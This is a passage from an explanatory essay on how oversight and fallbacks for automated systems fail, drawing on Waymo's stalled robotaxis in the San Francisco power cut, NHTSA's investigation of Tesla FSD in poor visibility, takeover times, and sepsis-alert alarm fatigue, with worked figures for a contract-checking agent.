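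Independent checks have drawbacks too. The bug search that Kaddour and colleagues tried roughly doubled the cost per task, and models told to check their own data for faults became much less accurate on good data. A narrow software check is often a better first choice. For example, a program can confirm that the payment clause the agent quotes appears on the page the agent cites.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

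On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The fallback was to wait for an answer from the worker, who, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), gives advice and does not take control.

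The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could often handle them, but the remote workers did not have enough time to answer the cars' requests for confirmation promptly. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some signals were dark by noon but caused no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

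Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it mistakenly counts stops as cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

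A modest rise in requests can overload a service like this. In February, Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each person answers a request in 30 seconds, so the staff can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 829 cars if each car asks for help ten minutes after its last answer. If each car asks after three minutes instead, it waits about two and a half minutes per request, even if no car in any other city needs help.

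*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars affected emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, with one call lasting 53 minutes, and spent most of the total 2 hours 36 minutes on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires. Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because ending new rides does not clear the cars already in the road.

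Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account mostly supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so helping each car separately may not clear a jam.

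Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power. A Waymo director says in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars with this information don't need to ask for help at dark signals. This removes the queue of requests, but also the check that remote workers provided. Whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often those workers used to stop a car from making a mistake, and Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include that figure.

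California also changed its rules. Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state is phasing in some of the provisions. Its summary mentions licences and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff.

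### Fallbacks that fail with the system

The power cut left hundreds of cars needing help at once, but Waymo's fallback suited cars that need help at different times. Some of Waymo's own sites also lost power, so the company began returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm.

Companies that rent AI models face a similar risk. Shelby warns that many services depend on the same few providers, and that a firm may have an accurate, well-documented system but no rehearsed way to continue without it. Suppose a company's main system and its backup each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If a fifth of the main system's failures come from a provider that the backup also uses, they fail together about once every 500 days.

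A human fallback can run out of capacity too. The paralegal normally reads about 22 long contracts a week and checks 30 short ones, which takes 17 hours at 20 minutes each. A warning raises the weekly total to 41 hours, and a suspension raises it to 74. The suspension would prevent wrong payments but cause late ones unless the company had a second trained reader, or at least a rule that puts the most urgent invoices first.

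### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Waymo's cars detected that they needed help. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras. The driver has to supervise the system at all times and take over when it can't drive safely.

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 in favour of cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 2.4 million vehicles. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system also lost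 track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla has developed an updated detector that, by the company's own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also found that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes. Some of the failures may have a shared cause, since the glare that hides a car from a camera can also hide the evidence that something is missing. A separate sensor might not have the same weakness.

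On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The latest step on record is NHTSA's letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which still refers to an "alleged defect". In it, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility, to alert the driver and then to disengage. Tesla's reply was due by 12 August.

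In the letter, the agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards. The agency says drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to act. It also asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

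### How long people take to take over

Most research on takeover times concerns cars that let drivers look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes an analysis of 520 cases from earlier research, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. At 108 km/h, a car travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79.

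The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because some drivers take much longer than most. Suppose half of drivers take over within 4 seconds and the times follow a right-skewed (lognormal) curve with an average of 4.8 seconds. A warning of 4.8 seconds would be too short for 38% of drivers. Giving 99% of them enough time would require a warning of about 16 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels nearly half a kilometre.

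These figures measure only when a driver starts to steer or brake deliberately. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. It also cites earlier findings that takeover quality also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. A useful request would therefore tell the driver what is wrong, for example that the cameras cannot see through the glare.

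Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers more time than they need, but get worse when it comes unnecessarily early. Drivers can mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. The researchers suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. That could help with a motorway exit, which a map shows in advance, but not with a sudden cloud of dust.

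### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

In early 2020, many US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

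The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported receiving too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts does not establish that the model had become worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could also explain the increase. Even accurate alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

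Alerts for a rare condition are often wrong even when the model is fairly good. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model detected 62% of those cases and gave false alerts in 12.4% of the stays without sepsis. Because stays without sepsis were far more common, there were six false alerts for every true one. To make half the alerts true without missing more cases, the model would have to cut its false-alert rate to about 2.1%.

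Staff who hear many unnecessary alarms may respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites a finding that only 10% to 20% of clinical alarms require intervention. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites several studies in which over 60% of alarms got no timely response. This evidence mostly concerns bedside monitors, but a nurse who receives AI alerts has to handle them alongside those alarms.

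Alarm fatigue slows responses to less serious alarms more than to serious ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% came from technical problems, such as a loose electrode. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms within 11 seconds and less serious ones within 132. When there were 48 more alarms an hour, staff typically took about ten seconds longer to respond to a less serious alarm, but less than half a second longer to respond to a serious one.

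Also, no one was responsible for watching the central screens, and a doctor said that colleagues might assume an alarm was someone else's problem. A company can avoid this by naming who must respond to each alarm and using different signals for serious and minor problems.

The contract company faces the same trade-off when it sets its warning threshold. If the error rate rises once a year, about seven in ten warnings at a threshold of 4.6 are genuine. At a threshold of 2.3, the warning would come about 43 checked contracts earlier, but the company would get around five false warnings a year, and only one warning in six would be genuine.
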